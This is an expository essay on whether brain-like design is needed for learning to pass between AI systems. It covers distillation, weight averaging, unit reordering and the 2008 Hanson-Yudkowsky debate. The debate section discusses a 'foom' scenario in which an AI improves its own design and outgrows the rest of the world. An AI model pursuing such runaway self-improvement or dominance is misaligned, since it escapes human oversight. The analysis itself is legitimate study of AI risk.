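# Whether an AGI must resemble the human brain for its learning to transfer to other systems

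## What can be transferred, and what "close to the brain" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with the general mental abilities of a person. *Position* (Park, 2026), a paper about memory in AI systems, defines it as a system with a human-level ability to learn, reason and apply knowledge in every cognitive domain. Such a machine might be able to pass on its skills more easily than people can. A surgeon with thirty years of practice cannot hand the skill to a colleague, who must also train for years, whereas a computer can copy a file in seconds. Whether a machine's skill can be copied like a file depends on how the machine works. One view is that learning will pass easily between AGIs only if their design follows that of the human brain. Another is that the two machines need only resemble each other. Some kinds of transfer may require neither.

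### What a trained network contains

The leading AI systems are artificial neural networks, which are programs made of very many simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Engineers call the units neurons because biological neurons loosely inspired them. The units typically form layers. Each unit receives numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by the strength of the connection that carried it, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the new number forward. The connection strengths are called weights. One version of Gemma 4, a family of models that Google lets anyone download, has 25.2 billion such adjustable numbers, according to the model page *Gemma 4 31B*.

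The architecture consists of the units, how they connect and how signals flow, all of which engineers fix in advance. Most leading models share one architecture, the transformer. Its attention mechanism helps the model focus on the parts of the input that matter most, such as the words that determine a sentence's meaning (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

A network's weights start at random values, called its initialisation. Training runs examples through the network, measures the error in its output and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Almost all such training uses backpropagation, an algorithm that works backwards from the output error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. After enough repetitions, the weights hold what the network has learned. Two networks with the same architecture but different initialisations can learn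 a task equally well and still end up with very different weights, because a unit in one network may do the job that a different unit does in the other.

Once training ends, a network's weights stay fixed, but the activity of its units changes with each input. The pattern of numbers across the units is the network's internal representation of that input. In a network that processes images, the early layers may respond to edges and simple shapes, and the deeper layers to faces or whole objects. Because these features emerge from training rather than being programmed in, two networks may or may not end up with the same ones.

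### What it means for learning to move

Learning moves from a sender to a receiver when the receiver gains an ability, a fact or a habit because the sender already had it. Two networks that each train on the same textbooks may end up knowing the same things, but nothing has passed between them. There are four main routes:

- Someone copies the sender's weights into the receiver, or blends them with the receiver's own.
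- The receiver trains on the sender's outputs until it reproduces them, a method that engineers call distillation.
- The sender's internal representations go straight into the receiver, usually through a small map that translates one system's patterns into the other's.
- The sender puts what it has learned into words and the receiver takes in the words, which is how the agents communicate in a framework that Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Beyond Tokens*, describe.

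The four routes have very different requirements, so there is no reason to expect one answer to cover them all. Copied weights are useless unless each number does the same job in the receiver as in the sender, while an explanation in English requires only that both systems can handle English.

### Measuring how much got across

A common measure is the share of the gap closed:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{receiver's score after} - \text{receiver's score before}}{\text{sender's score} - \text{receiver's score before}}$$

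Suppose the sender scores 80% on a test, and the receiver scores 50% before the transfer and 74% after it. The receiver has made up 24 points of a 30-point gap, so the share is 24/30, or 0.8. A share of 0 means no progress towards the sender, and a share of 1 means the receiver has caught up. The share can go above 1 if the receiver overtakes the sender, or below 0 if the transfer makes the receiver worse. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, call this share the gap recovery ratio. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls it "distillation effectiveness" and calls the remainder, 0.2 in the example, the "unrecovered share".

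Fu and colleagues applied the measure to an extreme case, training small language models on a single problem hundreds of times. At every step of the small model's attempts, a stronger model supplied its probabilities for the next word, and the training moved the small model's probabilities towards them. Training on one mathematics problem closed 69% of the gap after 300 rounds. In writing code, following instructions and using software tools, a single example closed 73%, 66% and 64% respectively. Each stronger model came from the same family as the small model it trained, so these results don't show how well the method would work between different families.

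The ratio is unreliable when the gap is small. If the sender scores 52 and the receiver starts at 50, one point gained by chance changes the share by 50 percentage points. For this reason, *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of small models that summarise and classify text, reports the raw differences next to every ratio. The choice of test matters at least as much. In that study, the trained model closed 92% of the gap on summary length but only 12% on one measure of faithfulness to the source. A high share also does not by itself show that the sender caused the gain. Any extra training might have helped the receiver as much, and to rule that out an experimenter has to give a second receiver the same amount of training without the sender.

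The "performance gap recovered" looks similar but measures something else. Burns and colleagues (2023) used it when they had weak models supervise stronger ones, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula, which measures improvement over the weak supervisor's score. If the supervisor scores 60, and the strong model scores 72 after training on the supervisor's answers but would score 80 with correct answers, the gap recovered is 12/20, or 0.6. A value of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct answers. A 0.6 on this scale is not comparable to a 0.6 on the other.

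### Four senses of "close to the brain"

People who call a machine brain-like can mean at least four things, and today's leading language models are brain-like to a different degree in each sense.

In the most literal sense, "close to the brain" means a neuron-by-neuron copy of a particular brain, or whole brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent an answer. An emulation would find the memory, or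 report that there was none.

By this standard, language models are not close to the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models from pure simulation to full emulation on several dimensions, and typical artificial networks get the lowest grade for cell types, because they have only one, and for time, because they don't model it. Nobody has emulated a human brain. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to see the individual connections is about a cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its neurons. Emulation of insect brains is further along. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the startup Eon Systems says it has connected an emulation of a fruit fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a simulated body.

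A machine could also follow the brain's principles without copying anyone's brain. It might learn by similar rules, or have a similar division into parts. On learning rules the usual verdict is that language models are far from the brain, because they learn by backpropagation. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review, gives three standard reasons to doubt that the cortex does the same:

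- A connection between two neurons would need to know about an error that arises further downstream, and the information available at the connection itself does not include it.
- The error would have to travel back through connections with exactly the same strengths as the forward ones, and no one has a good account of how the brain would keep the two sets matched.
- Cortical neurons fire in all-or-nothing spikes, while backpropagation needs smooth responses whose slope it can calculate.

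*This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026) disagrees. It argues that scientists have been wrong to doubt that the brain uses backpropagation since Francis Crick's sceptical article in 1989, and that several longstanding proposals show how a brain could do it. If that is right, language models are much closer to the brain in this respect than most people think. The two works still agree that no other learning rule yet matches backpropagation at scale.

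The distance between language models and the brain is easier to see in their layout. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), which proposes a bridge between the transformer and models of the brain, says that a close connection between language models and brain function had until then "proved elusive". People have an implicit memory, which builds habits and skills slowly through repetition and error, and an explicit memory, which depends on the hippocampus and can store an event after a single exposure. Park argues that the training of language models closely resembles the implicit kind, but that the models have no counterpart to the explicit kind, which Park thinks an AGI will need. This claim is about what a machine needs to think well, so even if it is true, it does not follow that the machine needs a hippocampus to share what it knows.

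A system can also be close to the brain in its physical machinery. In a brain, memory is part of the tissue itself, and no two pieces of tissue are identical. Some engineers build analogue chips that compute with voltages and other physical quantities, which makes them slightly similar to the brain in this respect. Leading language models run on digital chips. Google trained Gemini 3 Pro on its own digital processors, according to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the usual number of chips for a large training run in the tens or hundreds of thousands. The weights on these chips are stored numbers, so they can be moved to another set of chips and produce practically the same behaviour.

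The last sense concerns internal representations, where language models come closest to the brain. Researchers record the brain activity of people listening to a story, run the same story through a model, and fit a regression (a statistical formula) that predicts the brain activity from the model's internal states. They then test the formula on recordings they held back. Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) did this with ten hours of an audiobook and 22 language models in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*. The models' early layers best matched the early brain responses, and the deeper layers best matched the later ones. The match appeared in both transformers and recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time, but it depended on the model's size and how much preceding text it had.

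Researchers disagree about how much this likeness means. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that language models successfully predicted brain activity in speakers of Mandarin, English and French. But two popular explanations, that brains and models both work by predicting the next word or by compressing information, failed to account for which layers predicted best. The match may come mostly from word meanings that the brain and the model both encode, and so reveal little about whether they compute in the same way. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a harsher criticism of Centaur, a language model whose developers present it as a model of human cognition. It argues that a regression can force the model's states to match brain activity without explaining what those states represent. That seems a fair limit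 on what these scores can show, since a high score means that a simple formula can find some of the same information in both systems, which could still differ in nearly everything else.

### Two rival explanations

If someone built two AGIs as faithful copies of the human brain, and whatever one learned passed easily to the other, the transfer could be due to their resemblance to the brain or to their resemblance to each other. Easy transfer alone would not show which was responsible.

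One hypothesis, the brain hypothesis, is that transfer gets easier as a system's design approaches that of the human brain, perhaps because the brain organises knowledge in a form that travels well. The matching hypothesis is that transfer gets easier as sender and receiver approach each other, with the brain as just one design among many that a pair of machines might share. Telling them apart takes pairs in which the two resemblances come apart:

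| Sender and receiver | Brain hypothesis predicts | Matching hypothesis predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Two machines built to the human design | Easy transfer | Easy transfer |
| Two machines built alike, to a design unlike the brain | Hard transfer | Easy transfer |
| Two brain-like machines that differ from each other, such as emulations of two different people | Easy transfer | Hard transfer |
| Two machines unlike the brain and unlike each other | Hard transfer | Hard transfer |

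The second row is the most useful in practice because ordinary neural networks provide as many such pairs as needed. The third is harder to fill, partly because two machines that both match the brain very closely cannot differ much from each other. Such pairs exist only when the machines resemble the brain loosely or in different senses. The fourth row tests both hypotheses at once. If learning still transfers easily there by some route, that route depends on neither resemblance to the brain nor resemblance between the machines.

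When the receiver is a human, a sender that resembles the human brain also resembles its receiver, so the two hypotheses again make the same prediction.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were already arguing in 2008 over whether differently built AIs could share what they learn. No one can yet settle the question by direct experiment, because no AGI that closely copies a human brain exists. The indirect evidence comes from experiments on artificial networks, comparisons of networks with brains and of brains with one another, work on emulation and brain-like hardware, and arguments about machines that nobody has built. Some of this evidence can still settle narrow points. If learning passes easily between two networks that are nothing like a brain, then that route does not require a brain-like design, at least for systems of that kind. Extending this conclusion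 to an AGI is a further step, and it is safer for some routes than for others.

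## The dispute over whether differently built AIs can share what they learn

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the future of AI in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and some later material. "Foom" was their name for a scenario in which an AI becomes able to improve its own design, uses each improvement to find the next, and outgrows the rest of the world. Yudkowsky put the chance that a single AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at more than 10%, and Hanson put it below 1%.

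Part of the disagreement was about whether AIs could share what they learn. If other AIs can easily use what one AI discovers, they keep up with it, and the whole economy speeds up together. But an AI whose discoveries work only inside itself keeps the benefit, and its lead compounds. Near the end of the exchange, Hanson wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality", meaning whether growth would happen in one place or everywhere.

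Hanson had raised the issue on 16 November, in a list of factors that determine how far the winner of a technological race pulls ahead. Leaks of information narrow the lead, he wrote, and competitors can make better use of a leak if they share standards and design features. He thought this was why the first farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads than humans had gained over other animals. Yudkowsky agreed with these factors and added several more, including difference in design. He wrote that competitors with different designs will differ more in performance, and that this may work against shared standards.

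### Yudkowsky's case that sharing is hard

Yudkowsky set out his argument on 3 December in a post called "Permitted Possibilities and Locality". It concerned what he called cognitive content, roughly what a program has learned from its data, as opposed to the data itself. Someone writing a chess program in 2008 could get a database of stored games, but not a database of what another program had learned from them. Yudkowsky said that in most cases a programmer would find it easier to start from standard examples and have the new program redo all the learning.

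He blamed this largely on the variety of designs. He had seen the systems that researchers proposed at AGI conferences and found it very hard to imagine any two of them exchanging content directly. He thought that even creating a language for them to share simple facts would take an immense amount of work.

He also thought that two AIs with the same design would have trouble sharing what they learn. If two AIs running identical source code each see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further thoughts on that concept, so their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language". They could look at one apple at the same time, work out which concept each has for it, and build a common vocabulary from there, but this would need a special language designed for sharing. Modern networks that start from different initialisations have a similar problem.

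Yudkowsky allowed two exceptions. Engineers might deliberately build a family of AIs on the same code so that they could trade content, and the difficulty of translation would probably not stop superintelligences in the long run. He expected a "hump" between today's AIs and superintelligences, where greater sophistication makes sharing harder before it makes it easier. He gave no real argument for the hump beyond saying that it seemed so to him, and he was not sure that AIs would get over it before a takeoff began. He added that cheaper computing makes it more attractive to share the raw data and let each AI learn for itself.

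He then extended the argument from what AIs know to improvements in their code. A broad insight, such as a better general algorithm, might be worth selling to other AIs. But an AI that could understand the insight and build it into itself could already do AI research, and he thought the takeoff would have started by then. Less capable AIs with different designs would struggle to trade improvements at all. Sharing would therefore become practical too late to keep AIs level with each other. This conclusion depends on his view that an AI able to do AI research takes off quickly, which Hanson disputed.

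He feared for humanity even if sharing turned out to be easy. If AIs traded everything freely, he wrote, humans would be like a country that no one can invest in and that cannot adopt any of the new technology.

### Hanson's case that designs converge

Hanson replied three days later in a post called "Shared AI Wins". He argued that almost every technology starts out in a wide variety of forms and then settles on one that later seems obvious. His examples of forms that lost out included steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes. Once a standard takes hold, competitors make small variations on it, and those who stick with odd designs are marginalized. On this view, the variety at AGI conferences only showed that the field was young. He added that academic researchers had little reason to make their systems compatible because they cared more about writing papers than about making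 systems work, while commercial software firms try much harder to match standards.

Hanson thought that an AI would need a great deal of content, and so would have a strong reason to share. In a later post he defined a system's content as its small modular features and its architecture as its most important and least modular ones. He suggested that if many developers used shared architectures and content, and AIs improved mostly by accumulating more content, the whole AI sector might grow very fast, but no single project could easily get far ahead. Yudkowsky objected that a human baby seems to manage with raw data and a good architecture. Hanson answered that babies inherit a lot of information about which patterns to look for, and that adults then direct their attention and tell them things.

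The weak point in Hanson's case is the step from common designs to common content. Two cars of the same model can swap parts because a factory made the parts to the same drawings, but nobody designs the concepts inside a neural network. Hanson's favourite example of content was Cyc, a project in which people enter facts about the world by hand into one enormous database. Standards solve the problem there because everyone uses the same format. They don't solve it in the same way for content that each system learns for itself, which was the kind in Yudkowsky's apple example. Neither man was arguing about today's neural networks, and Yudkowsky said in the same series that he was "emphatically not" using them.

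In 2011 Hanson wrote that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to vast content and computing power, and only a little to general improvements in architecture. In 2013 he argued that the three great jumps in growth, which came with humans, farming and industry, all seemed to come mainly from better ways of sharing innovations, and that the gains had spread more equally each time. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate's predictions on the web forum LessWrong, reports that Yudkowsky came to accept that chess programs had benefited from shared techniques but kept his general position.

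In 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as support for his position. The program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go without learning from any human games, so it didn't need the expertise people had built up over centuries. Hanson replied that this was very weak evidence, since he had always accepted that narrow tools could make quick progress without much content. AlphaGo Zero is evidence about whether an AI needs what others have learned, but it doesn't show whether the AI could have absorbed that knowledge.

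### What they said about the human brain

Neither man made resemblance to the human brain a condition for sharing. Hanson's argument depends on a common standard, which any design could provide. He thought emulations of human brains, which he called "ems", might arrive before other advanced AI, and suggested that "shareable em contents" could then become the basis for shared improvements. In that case, the human design would be the standard because it arrived first. He also wrote that AIs with architectures modelled on ems would match human values more reliably, but that claim is about the AIs' values, not what they could learn from each other.

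Yudkowsky thought emulations would be especially bad at receiving improvements. He described the brain as a huge mass of undocumented "spaghetti code", never designed for upgrades and written for something completely unlike a modern processor. He considered the barriers to sharing large between AIs with different designs, far larger between AIs and emulated humans, and essentially absolute between AIs and biological humans. On this view, being a faithful copy of a brain makes it harder to take in what an AI has discovered, at least when the AI is not also a copy of a brain. Some of the difficulty comes from the mismatch between the two designs, and the rest comes from the brain being hard to modify, which would remain a problem even if both systems were emulations.

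Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, described a way to share learning without translating it between minds. An emulated person could study at very high speed and then be copied many times, and each copy would already have the new knowledge. Shulman worried that a team could use this to build a large and unusually loyal workforce. Hanson assumes that what one project learns also reaches its rivals, but copying that stays within one project would help a leader pull away.

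Chimpanzees are a possible counterexample to the view that similar brains are enough for learning to transfer. Yudkowsky noted that the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and that most of the architecture seems to be the same. Yet Hanson attributed humanity's enormous lead over chimpanzees largely to the difficulty of passing innovations between species. In his account, language made human culture more precise and portable, but chimpanzees could not copy enough of it to benefit. If he is right, a similar brain did not help much without a shared means of communication.

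### The 2023 review and its critics

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored the debate by whose followers would have been more surprised by the next fifteen years. The reviewer thought Hanson did a little better overall. Yudkowsky won on Cyc, which the reviewer called clearly the wrong approach, and narrowly on whether AI would arrive before emulations. Hanson won on the importance of computing power, and the reviewer called him "the clear winner" on sharing content. He also won on whether improvements to one AI project would help others, because a better transformer would be useful for speech, language and images.

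On content, the reviewer's first point was that AI had converged on neural networks and, to a large extent, on the transformer, as Hanson's argument implied. The others concerned what people could do with trained networks:

- Engineers could adapt a language model to handle images without enormous difficulty.
- They routinely reused the internal representations of BERT, a language model, and of networks trained on a large collection of labelled images, as a starting point for new tasks.
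- They could average the weights of two image generators that had diverged from a common model during later training, and get a sensible combination.

The reviewer accepted that AIs were not yet exchanging content on their own initiative, and counted what people did with them.

The reuse of trained networks is good evidence for Hanson's view. In 2008 Yudkowsky asked whether a programmer could buy any standard cognitive content off the shelf and plug it into a new system, and the answer is now yes. The averaging example is much weaker evidence, because two image generators that start from one trained model already share most of their concepts before their training diverges. They resemble two AIs that developed together and then saw different apples, and Yudkowsky had made an exception for something close to that.

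Several readers disagreed with the verdict in the comments. One would have given the point to Yudkowsky. They thought that averaging worked only for image generators, and that exchanging knowledge between two language models seemed "approximately impossible", apart from training one on the other's outputs. Another commenter replied that averaging also worked for image classifiers and language models, provided that they shared an initialisation and the early part of their training. The first commenter accepted the correction but argued that this condition was a huge obstacle, since the vast majority of large language models do not meet it. By the end the two mostly agreed on the facts, but they still disagreed about whether methods that need a common start, or that go through outputs, should count as sharing.

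Another commenter also sided with Yudkowsky, arguing that developers mostly retrain AI systems from scratch. That is a strong point, because a company that could easily move its last model's knowledge into a new one would have every reason to do so. However, retraining also slows the growth that Yudkowsky feared. The research organisation Forethought, in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, starts from a training time of about three months for a leading system. If the first AI that can fully automate AI research takes as long to train, Forethought's simple models suggest that a runaway improvement in software probably could not finish within ten months. If training runs have shrunk to a month or less by then, finishing that quickly becomes much more plausible. Forethought adds that improvements made after training might allow a very fast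 takeoff without any retraining. Yudkowsky had said that a two-year takeoff would serve his argument just as well, so a delay of this size weakens only the fastest versions of his scenario.

One commenter suggested that people rarely join two language models because most models train on nearly the same text and so know nearly the same things, which leaves little to gain. The same commenter expected that a model trained on code could be usefully joined with one trained on other text. Another doubted that anyone could easily take two transformers that had each learned a different fact and give both facts to both. These are the most useful remarks in the thread because an experimenter could test them.

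### Four claims to test

The debate mixes several claims, and a person can consistently accept some and reject others. Separating them makes it easier to see what would settle each one. A later commenter on the review complained that a prediction may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting if people still argue about whether it came true after its time has passed.

| Claim | Yudkowsky | Hanson | What would test it |
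|---|---|---|---|
| Designs converge as the technology matures | Saw no sign of it in 2008 | Yes | Whether leading systems come to share an architecture |
| AIs with the same design share easily | No, unless engineers build them for it | Yes, given common standards for content | Transfer between networks with one architecture that trained separately |
| AIs with different designs can hardly share | Yes, short of superintelligence | Expected few odd designs to survive | Transfer between networks with different architectures |
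| More advanced AIs become more opaque to one another | Yes, up to a point | Did not address it | Transfer between small networks compared with transfer between large ones |

The claim that designs converge has held up best so far, since most leading models are transformers. But it supports Hanson's position much less than it seems to, because he needed convergence to make sharing easy, and two transformers trained from different random weights are like the two AIs in the apple example. The claim about AIs with the same design therefore has to be tested on pairs trained from different random weights, because pairs that branch from one trained model will make sharing look easier than it generally is.

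Whether AIs with different designs can share what they learn will probably depend on how they share it. Yudkowsky was talking about sharing raw cognitive content, which corresponds most closely to copying weights or passing on internal representations. He had no objection to AIs sharing data, which he saw as the easier alternative. When one model trains on another's outputs, it receives something the other has learned in the form of data, and it is unclear from his argument whether this counts as sharing data or sharing cognitive content.

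The claim about growing opacity received the least attention. The reviewer wrote that content remains easy to swap as systems get smarter, but offered no measurements. Testing the claim about opacity would require repeating the same transfer at several network sizes and checking whether the share of the gap closed falls as the networks become more capable.

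## Copying and averaging trained weights

The quickest way to give one network what another has learned is to copy the weights. If the two networks have the same architecture, each weight has the same role in both. The receiver then behaves just as the sender does, mistakes included, and the share of the gap closed is 1. A company that runs one model on thousands of machines copies the weights each time it sets up another machine. If the architectures differ, a direct copy is impossible, because the weights of a layer with 4,000 units don't fit in a layer with 3,000.

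Copying weights also erases what the receiving system had learned. For two systems to benefit from each other's training, someone has to combine their weights. When that works, many copies of a model can train on different data at once and pool what they learn. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has compared this with the much slower way people share knowledge through speech.

### Averaging copies of one trained model

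Developers usually build a specialised model in two stages. Pretraining gives a network broad abilities from a large body of data, and fine-tuning then trains it further on a narrower task. Suppose a developer makes $k$ copies of a pretrained model with weights $\theta_0$ and fine-tunes each one separately, which gives $k$ sets of weights, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_k$. The simplest way to merge them is to average the numbers in each position:

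$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i$$

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, fine-tuned 72 copies of CLIP, a model that links images with text, to label photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, using different training settings for each copy. The best single copy labelled 80.38% of the test images correctly, and averaging the weights of all 72 gave 79.97%. The researchers then built an average one copy at a time, keeping a copy only if it did not lower accuracy on held-back images, and this scored 81.03%. With a larger model, the same method reached 90.94%, against 90.78% for the best single copy. These gains are small, probably because every copy was trained on the same photographs, so each added little to the others.

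Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, merged copies that had learned different things. They subtracted the pretrained weights from each copy's weights, which left only the change that fine-tuning had made. Then they added the changes from several copies to the pretrained weights:

$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{k}\tau_i$$

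The number $\lambda$ scales the changes, and the researchers chose it by testing on held-back examples. Setting $\lambda$ to $1/k$ gives the plain average again.

In "Editing Models with Task Arithmetic", researchers fine-tuned copies of CLIP on eight tasks, including recognising traffic signs and classifying satellite images, and added the resulting weight changes to the original model. Models with two of the changes kept 98.9% of the accuracy of the models fine-tuned on single tasks, on average, and the best model with all eight kept 91.2%. The changes for different tasks were nearly perpendicular to each other, and the researchers suspect that this is why they interfered so little. When they fine-tuned a language model on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting change from the original model, the share of toxic output fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. A random change of comparable size had no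 effect, so the changes carry specific learned content. The models in each experiment shared an architecture and a pretrained starting point.

Copies can also branch off during pretraining. Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, first trained one "seed" language model on mixed text. They then made eight copies and trained each on its own kind of text, such as court opinions. They scored the models by perplexity, which measures uncertainty about the next word. A perplexity of 14 means that the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely words. At the largest size, 1.3 billion weights, the models had these perplexities on the kinds of text the copies had studied:

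| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| One ordinary model with the same training budget | 14.2 |
| Equal average of the eight copies | 18.0 |
| Average weighted towards the copies that best fit the text | 13.4 |
| All eight copies running together | 13.0 |

The equal average was worse than ordinary training. The weighted average was better, but its weighting depends on the kind of text, so this method did not combine everything the eight copies had learned into one all-purpose model.

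### Why separately trained networks don't average

Averaging works position by position, so it assumes that the weight in a given position does the same job in both networks. Two networks can compute exactly the same thing and still break that assumption. Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two hidden units. Each unit applies relu, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The network computes

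$$f(x) = 2\cdot\text{relu}(x_1) + \text{relu}(x_2)$$

One version of this network has the unit for $x_1$ first, and another has it second:

| | Unit 1 receives | Unit 2 receives | Output weights of units 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | 2 and 1 |
| Version B | $x_2$ | $x_1$ | 1 and 2 |
| Average | $\tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$ | 1.5 and 1.5 |

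A and B give the same output for every input. In their average, both units do the same thing, and the output is

$$1.5\cdot\text{relu}\!\left(\tfrac{x_1+x_2}{2}\right) + 1.5\cdot\text{relu}\!\left(\tfrac{x_1+x_2}{2}\right) = 1.5\cdot\text{relu}(x_1 + x_2)$$

At $x = (1, -1)$ the original versions output 2 and the average outputs 0. At $(1, 1)$ all three output 3, so averaging does not change the output for every input. The average no longer treats the two coordinates of $x$ differently.

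Reordering the units within a layer doesn't change what a network computes, as long as each unit's connections move with it. A layer of $n$ units has $n!$ possible orderings ($n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 1$), which is 3,628,800 for ten units. The counts for separate layers multiply, and *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the total for a modest network with three layers of 512 units at roughly $10^{3498}$. The ordering a network ends up with depends on chance, so two networks trained separately will almost certainly end up with different ones.

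Researchers measure the damage from averaging with the loss barrier. The loss, $\mathcal{L}$, is the error that training tries to reduce. Mixing networks A and B in every proportion $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 traces a straight line between their weights, and the barrier compares the worst point on that line with the two ends:

$$\text{barrier} = \max_{\lambda}\ \mathcal{L}\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A + \lambda\theta_B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_A) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big)$$

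If the barrier is zero, no mixture does worse than A and B do on average.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used a version of this measure to find out how much two networks must share for mixing them to work. They made two copies of an image classifier with the same random starting weights and trained both on the same images, but in different random orders and with different random alterations. For every network except the smallest, mixing the two trained copies raised the error to the level of random guessing. This is close to Yudkowsky's apple example, but the shared starting weights and images made the conditions easier.

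The researchers then trained a single network before copying it and training the copies separately. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, copies made after only 3% of training could still have their weights mixed without a meaningful rise in error. ResNet-50, a larger classifier, needed 20%. Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which might have explained the result, so the researchers gave the copies of two networks a full-length training run after branching. The result was the same.

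Li and colleagues found something similar in language models. They normally trained a single seed model first and then copied it to start the others. When they skipped the seed training, all eight models still began with the same random weights, but averaging their trained weights gave perplexities in the thousands. Merging worked best when seed training made up about 60–70% of the total training. So a shared initialisation is usually not enough, and networks merge best when they also share some early training.

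### Keeping copies close enough to merge

Several training methods now produce the kind of deliberately compatible family of networks for which Yudkowsky made an exception. *PopulAtion Parameter Averaging (PAPA)* (2023) trains a group of networks on slightly different versions of the data and, every ten steps, moves each network's weights a little towards the group's average. This is meant to keep the networks different enough for each to contribute something, but similar enough for the final average to work.

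*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) builds on Li and colleagues' method. It averages only some parts of the specialised copies, including their attention layers. It keeps the copies' other main layers side by side, so much of what each copy learned stays in separate weights. A further round of training teaches the combined model to use these layers.

Averaging is even easier between snapshots of one network from a single training run. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such averages often perform better than the individual snapshots, because each snapshot comes from a slightly different region of possible weights. The benefit shrinks late in training, when the snapshots have become nearly identical. In general, merging helps little when the networks are too similar and fails when they are too different.

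### Undoing the reordering

If two networks differ only in the order of their units, researchers can reorder one to match the other before averaging their weights. In the example, swapping the two units in version B turns it into version A, so the average is also version A. Real networks differ in other ways too, so researchers can only match each unit to its closest counterpart.

Ainsworth and colleagues tested three ways to pair the units of two networks. The first runs the same inputs through both networks, records how strongly each unit responds, and finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest overall agreement. The second compares the weights directly, needs no data and takes seconds. The third learns the pairing by training and works best, but it takes far more computing time.

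The researchers tried these methods on image classifiers with the same architecture but different random initialisations. The barrier vanished on pictures of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, it vanished only when the networks had many more units per layer than usual. It fell by 67% on the harder ImageNet photographs.

A zero barrier shows that the merged network performs as well as its parents, but not that it combines what they learned. To test this, Ainsworth and colleagues divided a dataset of 100 image categories unevenly between two networks. One trained on 80% of the examples from half of the categories and 20% of the examples from the other half, and the other trained on the reverse. After reordering, the merged network had a lower loss across all the categories than either parent, but not a higher accuracy. It also did worse than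 a single network trained on all the data.

In these tests, wider networks were easier to merge, which is slight evidence against Yudkowsky's guess that more advanced AIs become more opaque to one another. But a wider network trained on the same task is not necessarily more sophisticated, and the harder task left a larger barrier.

Reordering has been less successful with models that have different pretrained starting points. *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024) reports that a performance gap remained after reordering, even with the standard repairs. One likely reason is that transformers can differ in more than the order of their units. Information held in one unit of one model may be spread over several units of another, in which case no one-to-one pairing of units can match the two models correctly. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) argues that accounting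 for these extra differences can reduce the barrier further or even remove it, and that the approach could extend to transformers of different widths.

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) extends this work to much larger models. It reports that large transformers pretrained separately can still be joined by a straight line between their weights with little or no loss barrier. It describes this as much harder than merging fine-tuned copies, because separate training runs often end in different regions of possible weights. A shared starting point therefore makes merging far easier, but models with the same design can be merged without one if someone finds a good alignment between them.

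### Merging different sizes and architectures

Models of different sizes don't have matching positions, so one must first be resized to match the other. In *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging*, Fan, Hou and colleagues (2026) resized models from Qwen, a family of openly available language models. They enlarged a small model by filling most of the new positions with zeros, so that it worked much as before. They shrank a large model by cutting off the extra units and layers. They then mixed the resized model with the other one without further training.

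The best mixture of a model with 14 billion weights and one with 32 billion averaged 0.7525 on 16 tests, against 0.7424 for the larger model alone. Mixtures that took between 10% and 90% from either model scored far worse. When the researchers mixed 1–5% of a cut-down 32-billion model into a 3-billion one, the smaller model's average rose from 0.5459 to 0.5716, closing about 13% of the gap between the two models. This overstates the gain because the researchers picked the mixing ratio that scored best.

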